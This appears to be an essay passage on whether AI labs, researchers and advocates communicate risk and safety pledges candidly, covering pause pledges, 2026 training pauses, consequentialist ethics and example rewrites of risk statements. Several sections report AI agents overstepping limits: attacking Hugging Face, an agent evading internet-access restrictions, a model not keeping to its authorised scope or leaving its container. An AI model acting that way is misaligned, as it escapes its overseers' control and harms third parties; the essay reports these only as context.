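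The commenter 1a3orn noticed that critics of the change tended to speak of promises and duties, while its defenders spoke of the greater good. Habryka replied that both were right, and that the case for punishing broken promises can itself be based on consequences, since people can't rely on future pledges if breaking one goes unpunished. The split between critics and defenders resembles the pattern in the trolley experiments, but it is weak evidence that the defenders' reasoning made people trust them less, because the critics already had a broken promise to object to.

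### OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, has a similar escape clause. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer produces a highly dangerous system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

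These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI decides whether they are met. The clause may also not last long, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company planned to revise its rules after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

A company can also keep a commitment by refusing a demand to break it. In early 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

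Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for this refusal, even if the particular choices were unwise. He has more hope for a lab that takes a stand now than for one that says it will do so later. A company that refuses like this faces the consequences immediately, and everybody can see whether it gave in.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn were also actions rather than promises. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models,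 according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This pause covered running models that can operate other software, as well as training them.

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in those tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

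Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. This partial pause of several weeks probably doesn't meet that condition.

These episodes weaken the claim that no lab can slow down alone, at least for pauses lasting weeks. They are poor evidence that pledges work, since the companies were reacting to their own models' misbehaviour. OpenAI has said it will resume the paused work when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, but outsiders can't tell when that will be or which safeguards would be enough.

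### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that labs accept embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside the company). He also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

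Insiders could check things that the public can't, such as whether a company ran a test properly or hid a bad result. But unless they can also stop a training run, the company still decides what to do about their findings. The pledge was less than a month old in early October, too recent to judge how well it works. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a sensible minimum. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

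President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

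| Case | Trigger | Exit | Outside check | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–2026 | A model outgrows its safeguards | Board amendment, emergency and, from 2024, a careless rival | Review of procedures, not of decisions | Potentially months of lost training, but Anthropic withdrew the pledge |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | A model that can automate AI research, plus a clear lead or careful rivals | Loss of the lead, or another rewrite | Outside review in some cases | Publishing awkward findings, and perhaps a delay |
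| OpenAI's clause on rivals | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | The clause is itself an exit | OpenAI must announce the change | Embarrassment at lowering its standards |
| Refusal of the Department of War's terms | The department's demand | Anthropic could have given in at any time | The department knew the answer at once | Government business |
| OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Misbehaving agents and poor test results | OpenAI's own confidence in new safeguards | No outsider decides when work resumes | Weeks of training and a delayed product |
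| Embedded evaluators | None needed, since the evaluators are always there | Either company can end the arrangement | The evaluators themselves | Some secrecy, and the risk of bad publicity |
| White House accord | None | Any company can ignore it | An auditor | Small, unless the auditor is strict |

Anthropic's original pledge had the clearest trigger of the seven, but the company dropped the pledge before keeping it became burdensome. The refusal and the pauses had immediate downsides for their companies, but outsiders can infer little from them about what either company will do next time.

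### Whether anyone's trust changed

Several people say they trust Anthropic less since it dropped its commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund report the same about others. These commentators follow AI closely, and some already distrusted the company. Habryka had opened a prediction market, where people could bet on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. By April 2026 traders put the chance at about zero. But Anthropic had by then removed most of what could force a pause, so traders would have bet that way even if they trusted the company as much as before.

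Within days of the refusal of the department's terms, Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Some new users may have admired the stand, and others may have downloaded the app because it was in the news, so the ranking is better evidence of public attention and goodwill than of trust.

There is only commentary on OpenAI's pauses, the embedded evaluators and the accord. Quinnipiac's September poll on trust in the leaders of AI companies came out the day after the accord was signed, so respondents almost certainly answered before the signing. They were also judging the industry's leaders in general. A respondent who had heard about the pauses might have thought OpenAI was behaving responsibly, or that its models must be frightening if even OpenAI had stopped.

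## Whether someone who calculates can honestly speak in rules

A lab leader could treat the research on trust as advice about wording. Suppose she decides everything by its consequences, learns that people trust rule-keepers more, and announces, "We will never release a model that could help terrorists, because that would be wrong." Privately she plans to keep the rule only while the trust it earns is worth more than the sales it prevents. She has deliberately misled her listeners into believing that no amount of money would change her mind.

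Speakers can also mislead people without planning to. By Holden Karnofsky's account, Anthropic did so with the pledge to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Taking integrity literally*, the blogger Ben Hoffman describes the general problem that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to imply that you should trick people for the greater good.

### A morality kept from the public

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that conclusion, within limits, in *The Methods of Ethics*. *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a set of extracts for students, reprints the passage. An esoteric doctrine is one that its believers keep from outsiders.

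Sidgwick thought that truthfulness and promise-keeping generally make people happier. But someone who judges acts by happiness will sometimes find that breaking one of these rules would do more good. In a society of "enlightened Utilitarians", that person could say so openly. In the society we have, teaching the exception might weaken respect for the rule and do more harm than good. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do, and to recommend in private, something that it would be wrong to advocate in public. He admitted that most people would reject this idea, and thought utilitarians had strong reasons to want them to. So he wrote, in a published book, that the belief that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret.

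Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, called this sort of arrangement "Government House utilitarianism", after the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence. In such a society, an elite calculates and governs, while the majority may not share its beliefs. They thought few utilitarians would welcome this and nobody else had good reason to. A frontier lab would look rather similar if its executives privately weighed the risk of extinction against possible cures while its press office talked about duty. The people at risk couldn't dispute the weighing, because they wouldn't know about it.

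Immanuel Kant proposed a test in 1795 that rules out such secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that actions that bear on other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle somebody acts on. The lab leader fails this test, since "we will keep our promise until it stops benefiting us" works only while nobody knows about it.

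Philosophers now mostly associate this publicity condition with Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). The condition says that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know and openly accept. Brad Hooker adds in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that people must be able to teach the rules and use them to justify their behaviour to others. Hooker chooses moral rules by their results, so a consequentialist can accept the condition.

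In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They have a good logical case, because a theory can be true even if some people would behave worse for believing it. A critic who simply insists on openness also assumes the point in dispute, because a consequentialist judges openness, like everything else, by its results.

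Singer's own case shows how this view can damage a speaker's credibility. He became famous for arguing that people in rich countries must give away far more than they do. In *One World* (2002) he wrote that if advocating a very demanding morality would have worse consequences, we ought to advocate a less demanding one. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, noticed that Singer now recommended giving about 10% of income, and suspected that he still held the more demanding view. Caplan later claimed, in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, that an interview with Singer had confirmed this. Even if Caplan is wrong, nobody can tell what Singer believes from the 10% recommendation alone, because he has published a reason for asking for less than he thinks right.

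A lab leader known to share Singer's view would have the same trouble with every pledge. Sidgwick's permission depends on secrecy, which a leader would struggle to maintain because people leave frontier labs and write about what they heard there, as Jacob Coxon did.

### Following a rule for the sake of its results

Someone who cares only about results can still adopt a rule sincerely. R. M. Hare, in an essay in the collection that Sen and Williams edited, imagines an archangel who knows all the facts, reasons by consequences and has to bring up ordinary children. The archangel would instil general principles so deeply that the children would feel repugnance at breaking one. He wouldn't teach them to calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time and the information and would deceive themselves in their own favour.

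Hare calls these level-1 principles. Level-2 thinking is the archangel's kind, which the rest of us should attempt only in "a cool hour", when we have time to find the facts and aren't tempted to argue in our own favor. We need it to choose the principles, settle conflicts between them, and deal with very unusual situations. Hare accepts that people who live this way will sometimes do the wrong thing, because they are too reluctant to break a promise they ought to break. But he thinks more people, including himself, are in danger of dropping their principles too easily.

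The heads of frontier labs are in much the same position as the children. They have little time, don't know what their next model will be able to do, and would profit from deciding that it is safe. One of them could conclude in a calm moment that following a fixed rule would serve the world better than relying on her own judgement in the middle of a race. If she then felt bound by the rule, she could honestly speak in terms of it and tell anyone who asked why she had adopted it.

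Sen and Williams doubted that the two levels of thinking could coexist. If the same person does both at different times, she may be unable to keep her principles while knowing that they are only a device. If some people do the calculating and others hold the principles, the result is Government House utilitarianism again. A company could easily end up like that, with a board that calculates and recruiters who sincerely tell applicants about the company's principles.

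In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Paul Christiano (2016) proposes a way to keep one's word without separating the levels. He says he chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, but when he imagines choosing it, he pretends that his choice makes everybody know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise to you, he considers how much worse things would have gone if you had known all along that he would break it in these circumstances. Often they would have gone much worse, since he usually makes a promise because he wants you to believe it.

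He argues that betraying someone isn't much safer when they are unlikely to find out. Suppose you would notice one kind of betrayal half the time and another only 5% of the time. To deter both equally, you have to react ten times as strongly to the one you rarely notice, because 0.05 × 10 equals 0.5 × 1. People do seem to judge a betrayer's character more harshly when the betrayer expected to get away with it.

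Christiano doesn't promise always to tell the truth. He says he will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal something he wants to hide. This exception is small for an ordinary person, but for an AI executive it could cover many of the questions that matter, because a reporter can infer a good deal from "I can't discuss whether our new model can do that." Six years later Christiano still broadly endorsed the post, but with less conviction. He had come to think that his attempts to justify every moral norm by its consequences were partly motivated reasoning.

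Other writers think that integrity of this kind is still based on calculation, and that people want conviction. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks which of two surgeons you would choose in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never murder a patient for organs because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob would never do it either, but only because somebody might find out. Most people would presumably choose Andrew, since Bob might one day decide, perhaps correctly, that nobody would find out. This gives Bob a reason to adopt Andrew's attitude, if he can.

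One commenter asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend to be like Andrew. Another replied that people can partly read each other's motives, so the safest way for Bob to seem like Andrew is to be like him. This argument applies better to surgeons than to companies, which have no face to read. But a company can let someone else make the decision, which Bob can't easily do.

### The toxin puzzle

Even someone who sincerely wants to make a pledge may be unable to mean it. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

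A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would accept a day's illness for the money. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. Your son suggests promising to drink it to somebody who won't release you, or signing a contract to give everything you own to a political party you dislike if you don't. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, so as midnight approaches you are left telling yourself that you will drink the toxin.

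Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe.

A lab that promises to halt training in two years may face the same difficulty. The promise earns it trust, recruits and gentler regulation now. By the time the halt is due, the lab will already have had those benefits, and halting will cost it money. If its leader expects to have no reason to halt then, she can't sincerely intend to do it.

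Some philosophers think you can intend to drink. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) examines the argument that if drinking the toxin is rational, you can intend to do it. The dispute is then whether drinking is rational once the money has arrived. Under Christiano's rule it seems to be, since he would have to imagine that by refusing to drink he had revealed to the billionaire's scanner that he would refuse.

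A lab doesn't have to settle this, because it is free to use the arrangements the son suggests, which work like the burned bridge in Schelling's example. A leader who could make such an arrangement but prefers to rely on her own firm intentions should ask herself why.

### When a pledge is candid

The argument that a calculating speaker can honestly make a rule-like pledge goes as follows:

1. A speaker misleads people with a pledge only by giving them a false belief about what she will do, why she will do it, or when the pledge will lapse.
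2. If she will in fact keep the pledge, she gives no false belief about what she will do.
3. If she gives her real reason, she gives no false belief about why.
4. If she states when the pledge would lapse, she gives no false belief about that.
5. So a pledge that meets all three conditions is candid, even if she arrived at it by calculating.

The premise about keeping the pledge is too weak. A lab that secretly plans to ignore its pledge will still keep it if its models never reach the danger threshold. The premise should therefore require that the speaker *would* keep the pledge if the models reached the threshold. A chief executive can say this only about herself, because her successor may not keep the pledge, so she should also tell people what would bind the company after she leaves.

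The premise about reasons doesn't require her to list every motive, but she does have to mention any reason without which she would drop the rule. A lab may adopt a rule because it fears a disaster, wants to impress regulators and hopes to recruit worried researchers. If it would abandon the rule as soon as regulators lost interest, a speech about protecting humanity gives the wrong reason.

Nobody can list every circumstance in which a pledge should lapse, and in ordinary life we don't try. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that people tell their friends "I'll be there for you whatever happens", although almost all of them would turn in a friend who proved to be a serial killer. Christiano answered that the sentence is straightforward if you mean what people will take you to mean. Listeners already understand that exception, but they wouldn't have guessed that Anthropic might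 relax its pledge because of a careless rival, an exception it put in a footnote. A speaker should therefore state, alongside the promise, any exceptions that listeners wouldn't expect, and say who will decide unforeseen cases.

The opening premise omits that people also draw conclusions from a speaker's tone. "We have a sacred duty never to do this" suggests that she thinks the act is wrong in itself. If she thinks only that a fixed rule gives better results, the phrase misleads people even when she keeps the rule and explains when she would abandon it. So she also has to avoid moral language she doesn't mean.

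With these repairs, I think the argument succeeds. A calculating leader could say, "We will not release a model that gives novices real help with biological weapons. We have made this a fixed rule because we would profit from judging the danger small and don't trust ourselves to judge it fairly. The rule ends only if a regulator takes over the decision." She would be reporting only her calculations and their results, and hiding nothing her listeners need to know.

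### Whether the reason and the exit spoil the signal

The obvious objection is that people trust rule-keepers because they don't seem to calculate, so a leader who explains her calculation removes the reason people trusted her. Saying when she would abandon the commitment makes this worse, because it shows she has already imagined doing so. Huppert and colleagues found that people judge openly nuanced moral positions harshly, which supports the objection, though they weren't studying companies' pledges.

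Listeners probably care which calculation a speaker reveals. If she says "We keep this rule because breaking it would cost us more than it earned", they learn that a big enough reward would change her mind. If she says "We made this a rule because we don't trust our own judgement when money is at stake", they learn that she has tried to stop herself from recalculating. The conditions for ending a rule differ in the same way. A rule that ends when a regulator takes over gives the lab no private advantage, but one that ends when the lab thinks a rival is close lets the lab drop it just when that would benefit the lab.

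Careful wording may not remove the whole loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people would trust a lab that made an unconditional pledge, and 45% would trust one that stated its exit. If the lab hid the exit and then had to use it, trust would fall to 10%. When *q* is the chance of having to use it, the hidden exit gives an expected level of trust of:

60 − 50*q*

If *q* is the chance that a lab will need its exit, hiding the exit and stating it both give an expected trust level of 45 when *q* is 0.3. A lab that puts *q* at only 5% can expect 57.5 by hiding the exit, 12.5 points more than by stating it, so self-interest won't make it candid. A lab that states its exit only because *q* is above 0.3 is still managing its audience, even though the audience benefits.

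A candid speaker has to accept this loss of trust. Some of that trust rested on a false belief about her, so she had no right to it. Experiments on uncalculating cooperation found weak effects, which suggests the loss may also be small, but none tested a pledge that stated its reason and the conditions for abandoning it.

### Speaking bluntly about extinction

People who warn about AI face the same temptation to say what works. Coxon says executives give in to it when they talk to the press. Advocates soften their warnings too, often by describing a nearer, more believable harm than the one that worries them most.

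Nate Soares thinks this is a mistake. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people to say what they believe plainly and without embarrassment. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

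Soares also argues that listeners notice when a warning doesn't match its proposed remedy. SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, was vetoed. A friend who had helped to draft it thought it was slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it was too timid, because a demand for annual reports would look "fishy" if its backers believed everyone might die. He concedes that the evidence fitted both views.

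Soares's main evidence is the praise that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky received for their book about extinction. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The sample is small, and Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that cold emails to celebrities mostly failed. The post also asked readers to pre-order the book, so he had a motive to find the praise impressive. His friend was surprised by the endorsements but pointed out that a blunt approach that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

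People can be blunt without sounding certain. One commenter, who rejects the claim that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence, agreed that people should state their own views without shame. Another warned that if you treat a disputed claim as obvious, your listeners may wonder whether you think they are idiots. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend.

### Leading with nearer harms

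Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, share much of Soares's worry about extinction but give nearly the opposite advice. They want campaigners to start with jobs, children and relationships, because they expect people to push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. They admit that they inferred this from psychology in other fields and have no experiments showing that it applies to AI. People in the surveys at Harvard and by the Existential Risk Observatory tended to raise their estimates of the danger after hearing warnings about extinction, which doesn't look like wholesale rejection.

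They do have direct evidence about messages. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each of 15 questions showed four messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

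This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages would move people to sign a petition. Three messages per theme is a small sample of what could be said, and one badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental-health average. Nobody in the test had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of losing one to politics.

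Soares and Trippenbach's team could both be right. An official who can spend an evening on the subject may respect a blunt speaker, while a stranger comparing single sentences picks the one about children. Neither measured whether listeners trusted the speaker more, or what they thought of a campaigner whose larger worry became known later.

### When emphasis becomes concealment

A leaflet can't cover everything, so choosing a theme isn't dishonest in itself. Trippenbach and colleagues want laws on testing, outside audits, liability and whistleblower protection. Parents who fear what chatbots do to teenagers have good reason to want those laws, whatever they think about extinction. The paper also states openly that its larger aim is to build institutions that could later handle catastrophic risks.

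A campaigner who leads with nearer harms starts to conceal something when her listeners' decision depends on what she has left out. Suppose she thinks extinction is the greatest danger from AI:

| What she says | Emphasis or concealment? |
|---|---|
| "Chatbots are harming some teenagers, so companies should have to test them before release." | Emphasis, if she believes it and wants the tests for that reason too |
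| Asked what worries her most: "Losing control of superintelligence, but you can support this law without agreeing with me." | Neither, because she has told them |
| Asked what worries her most: "Our children's safety online." | Concealment, because her answer is false |
| "To protect teenagers from chatbots, we must limit the size of training runs." | Concealment, because she wants the limit for another reason and parents can't judge it by the one she gave |

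To apply Christiano's rule, she can imagine that every parent who signs her petition already knows why she chose that message. If they would still sign, she has chosen what to emphasize, but if she would be embarrassed or they would want their names back, she has been using them. Trippenbach and colleagues foresee that companies might call such campaigns a moral panic, and a campaigner who hid her reasons would make that charge much easier to believe.

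Soares sets a stricter standard, calling it cowardly for someone who fears superintelligence to say only that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. I think that goes too far for a hearing about bioweapons, where the remark is true and relevant. The charge is fair when an official has asked what the speaker is afraid of. Soares's example of a brave statement is a builder saying that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that he is trying to build it because he expects to do it better than the next person. Listeners may dislike the builder, but they know his position.

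Understating a danger is worse than choosing which danger to discuss. Parents can judge a law on chatbots without knowing a campaigner's p(doom), but when a reporter asks a lab leader how dangerous her company's work is, the public has little other information. If Coxon is right about the executives, their measured answers misled people about exactly what they were asked. A leader may have good reasons to keep an unreleased model's abilities confidential, but she can say that she is doing so and still say that she is afraid.

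## How advocates, researchers and lab leaders can adjust what they say

A lab leader who says she is afraid of AI tells the public something useful, but people will then want to know why she is still building it and what would make her stop. Advocates and university researchers who say the same thing have less to explain because they aren't creating the danger, so they need different advice from lab leaders.

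Advocates who ask for restraint rarely propose harming some people to benefit others. They more often get into trouble by presenting a calculation that seems to justify any action. Researchers should give the public their real estimates, because people consult them to find out what they think. Lab leaders have to say what limits their own conduct, and if they have no such limits, rewording their arguments won't help.

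Some of the advice below is supported by experiments, some only by a real case, and some only by argument. The experiments on trust covered topics such as vaccines, drugs and the death penalty, so even the best-supported advice may not apply to AI.

### A researcher's figure

Suppose a researcher tells a journalist, "There's a 10% chance that AI will kill us all." The fuller version below, like the two later rewrites, is an illustration written for this reference, with invented details.

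> "I'd guess there's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036. Nearly all of that comes from AI far more capable than people, which nobody has built. I think there's a 40% chance that somebody builds it by then, and a 25% chance that it kills everyone if they do. I study how models behave when they think nobody is watching, so I know something about whether we could control such a system and very little about whether it could kill everyone. If we learn to detect a model that is hiding its aims, I'll lower the number. I'm working on that, and I'll publish my estimate again each January and explain any change."

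The researcher still says 10%, but now gives the outcome, the time span, the condition, the basis for the figure, and what she will do about it. This answers the suspicion that she made the number up or wants attention. It isn't meant to reduce the trust penalty, since someone who only states a risk hasn't endorsed any harm. The drawbacks are that critics now have three numbers to dispute and will quote "very little" in hostile articles, and that she has to publish an estimate every January, even when she would rather not.

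In September 2026, newspapers attached Jacob Coxon's deadline to Evan Hubinger's percentage, which is a reason to put the outcome and the date in the same sentence as the number. Most reports will quote only one sentence of a long statement, so the opening sentence has to make sense on its own.

The same episode is a reason to state the condition under which a risk would arise, since Hubinger had to explain afterwards that he wasn't worried about present models. Paul Christiano avoided this in a post that Axios quotes, writing that humanity would permanently lose control if it built superintelligence "without more robust alignment". A researcher can also name the abilities that today's systems lack, so that listeners can watch for them in the news. Axios lists several that AI would need for the worst outcomes, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

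The basis for an estimate is harder to convey, because a single percentage mixes evidence with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Similarly, someone who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, or might be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest.

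Lohn wants officials to ask anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. A researcher can answer both questions before anyone asks. This advice rests on argument alone, though earlier experiments on other subjects found that admitting uncertainty in numbers lowers trust only slightly.

Coxon's critics also wanted to know what people should do about the risk. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called this "the most essential question" and complained that he hadn't answered it. A researcher who doesn't know the answer can say so, and can still say what she is doing herself.

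### How climate scientists and intelligence analysts do it

Intelligence analysts have long had to describe uncertain dangers to people who must act on them. Under the *Analytic Standards* (2015) of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts should make clear the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, explain the basis for their judgement, separate evidence from assumptions, and name developments that would change their minds. The researcher in the example does most of this.

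Analysts may not shape an assessment to promote a policy, and researchers who end every estimate with a demand risk doing so. A researcher who wants a law should give the estimate first and argue for the law separately, so that listeners can accept one without the other. Saying what she herself will do doesn't raise the same problem.

A researcher who has a probability in mind should give the number, because official definitions of words such as "unlikely" vary and can mislead. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the United Nations climate panel, defines "unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 33%. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5 to 20%. A 12% chance of human extinction would therefore be "unlikely" in a climate report and "very unlikely" in an intelligence briefing, and most people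 would find either word reassuring.

The climate guidance also gives a serious reason not to state a probability. When scientists know little about the processes behind a quantity, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to assign even a level of confidence, but to describe how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. For AI extinction, that description would probably be "limited evidence, low agreement". This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that p(doom) figures make guesses look like measurements. American intelligence analysts are told nearly the opposite, that they should not avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong.

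Part of the disagreement comes from who is speaking. A committee on AI risk would do well to copy IPCC authors, who write joint findings for governments. When a senator asks someone who has thought about the danger for ten years for her own opinion, she should give her number and say that it is a guess. She should probably not add that she has "moderate confidence" in it. According to the National Intelligence University, American agencies struggled for years to apply such labels consistently because the original rules never defined them.

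Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before discussing them. Safety teams at frontier labs could easily do the same. If ten colleagues who have worked together for years all put the risk at 10%, an outsider can't tell whether they reached that estimate independently.

### An advocate's sum

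An advocate might say, "Even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, so almost any spending on safety is worth it." The illustrative rewrite puts a demand in the headline: "Nobody should train a more powerful AI model until independent testers have shown that people can shut down the last one." The sum comes further down the same page:

> "We think there's at least a 1% chance that AI kills everyone this century. With eight billion people alive, that means 80 million deaths on average. We guess this rule would remove a tenth of the danger, saving 8 million lives on average. Nobody can measure the danger or how much the rule would reduce it. If you think the danger is a thousand times smaller, the rule would save 8,000 lives on average, and we'd still want it, because regulators would learn which models are hard to shut down."

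The advocate has kept the calculation and added an estimate of how much the rule would help. She has dropped only the claim that almost any spending is worth it. That claim can make listeners suspect that she would accept any conclusion the arithmetic led to, and they can't tell what she would refuse to do for the sake of 80 million lives. Her new version loses the shocking number in the headline, and opponents can attack her guess about how much the rule would help.

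She may also win less support. In the first experiment of *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) gave British adults who hadn't yet had a COVID-19 vaccine either a persuasive message based on the health service's website or a balanced one that covered side effects and uncertainties. The two groups rated their messages about equally trustworthy, at 5.28 and 5.39 out of 7. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced message more and felt less angry reading it.

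The second experiment was about nuclear power. Participants found the balanced message more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power significantly more strongly. So an advocate who shows the weak points in her case may gain trust but win less support. Kerr and colleagues changed several features of the messages at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

People also don't always recognise openness. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a study in which 763 people chose which of several vaccine messages they found most trustworthy. About 28% chose one that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks, and 29% chose one that gave only the benefit, as a relative risk, which tends to sound bigger. An advocate who publishes her calculation can't count on being trusted more for it, so she has to do it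 because she thinks readers deserve to see it.

An advocate can leave her risk estimate out of the headline when people can judge the proposal without it. Someone who thinks extinction is absurd might still want a working off switch on a system that can break into other companies' computers. But most people would accept a worldwide halt to AI development only if they shared her view of the danger, so in that case the estimate should be near the top. When it isn't in the headline, it should still be on the same page or in her answer to the first question, not in a technical appendix that nobody opens. This advice rests on the argument that choosing what to emphasize becomes concealment when people's decisions depend on what is left out.

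Campaign groups mostly advise plain language. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk" and citing real incidents instead of using hyperbole. This is sensible advice from practitioners, but it isn't evidence of what works. The nearest evidence is the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which didn't measure trust in the speaker.

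### A lab leader's reason to keep building

The hardest statement to repair gives a risk and then a reason for running it: "I put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but the cures could be extraordinary, and if we stop, someone less careful will build it." In the last of the three illustrations, the lab leader says:

> "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI kills most people by 2040, whoever builds it. I'm still building it because I hope for extraordinary cures, and because I think our safety research does a little more good than our competing with other labs does harm. We've published that estimate, and one of the three outsiders who checked it disagrees with us. I also stand to make a fortune, so this shouldn't be my decision alone. We won't start training our next model until government testers confirm that they can shut down the current one. That promise has already held us up since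 March, and the testers are free to tell you if we break it."

She has kept the figure, the cures and the argument about rivals. Her additions are meant for people who fear that she would sacrifice them, can't predict what she will do, or think she is calculating in her own favour. These additions have serious drawbacks. Her company has lost months of training and could lose many more because of the testers, and reporters will quote the outsider who disagrees.

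A speechwriter can't supply the testers or the delay. If nothing outside the company limits what it does, an honest revision would be much shorter: "Nothing outside this company would stop us from training the next model, and I think the law should change that." Saying this might earn the lab leader little trust, but people would understand their own situation.

The trust experiments support this advice only indirectly, because the researchers did not test whether an outside limit restores trust in a leader who still accepts the risk.

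In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had asked for or fully answered most of his questions. For example, it hadn't addressed how many times in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. The best reply to a question like this is to give the number or, if a confidentiality agreement or police inquiry prevents that, to say so.

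Lab leaders should be careful with a technique that suits researchers. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving the chances of both dying and surviving, because people react worse to a 10% chance of death than to a 90% chance of survival. But a lab leader who mentions the 90% can seem to be arguing for going ahead, as Dario Amodei seemed to one journalist when he gave odds of 25% and 75%. Leaders who give both numbers should say immediately whether they are making that argument.

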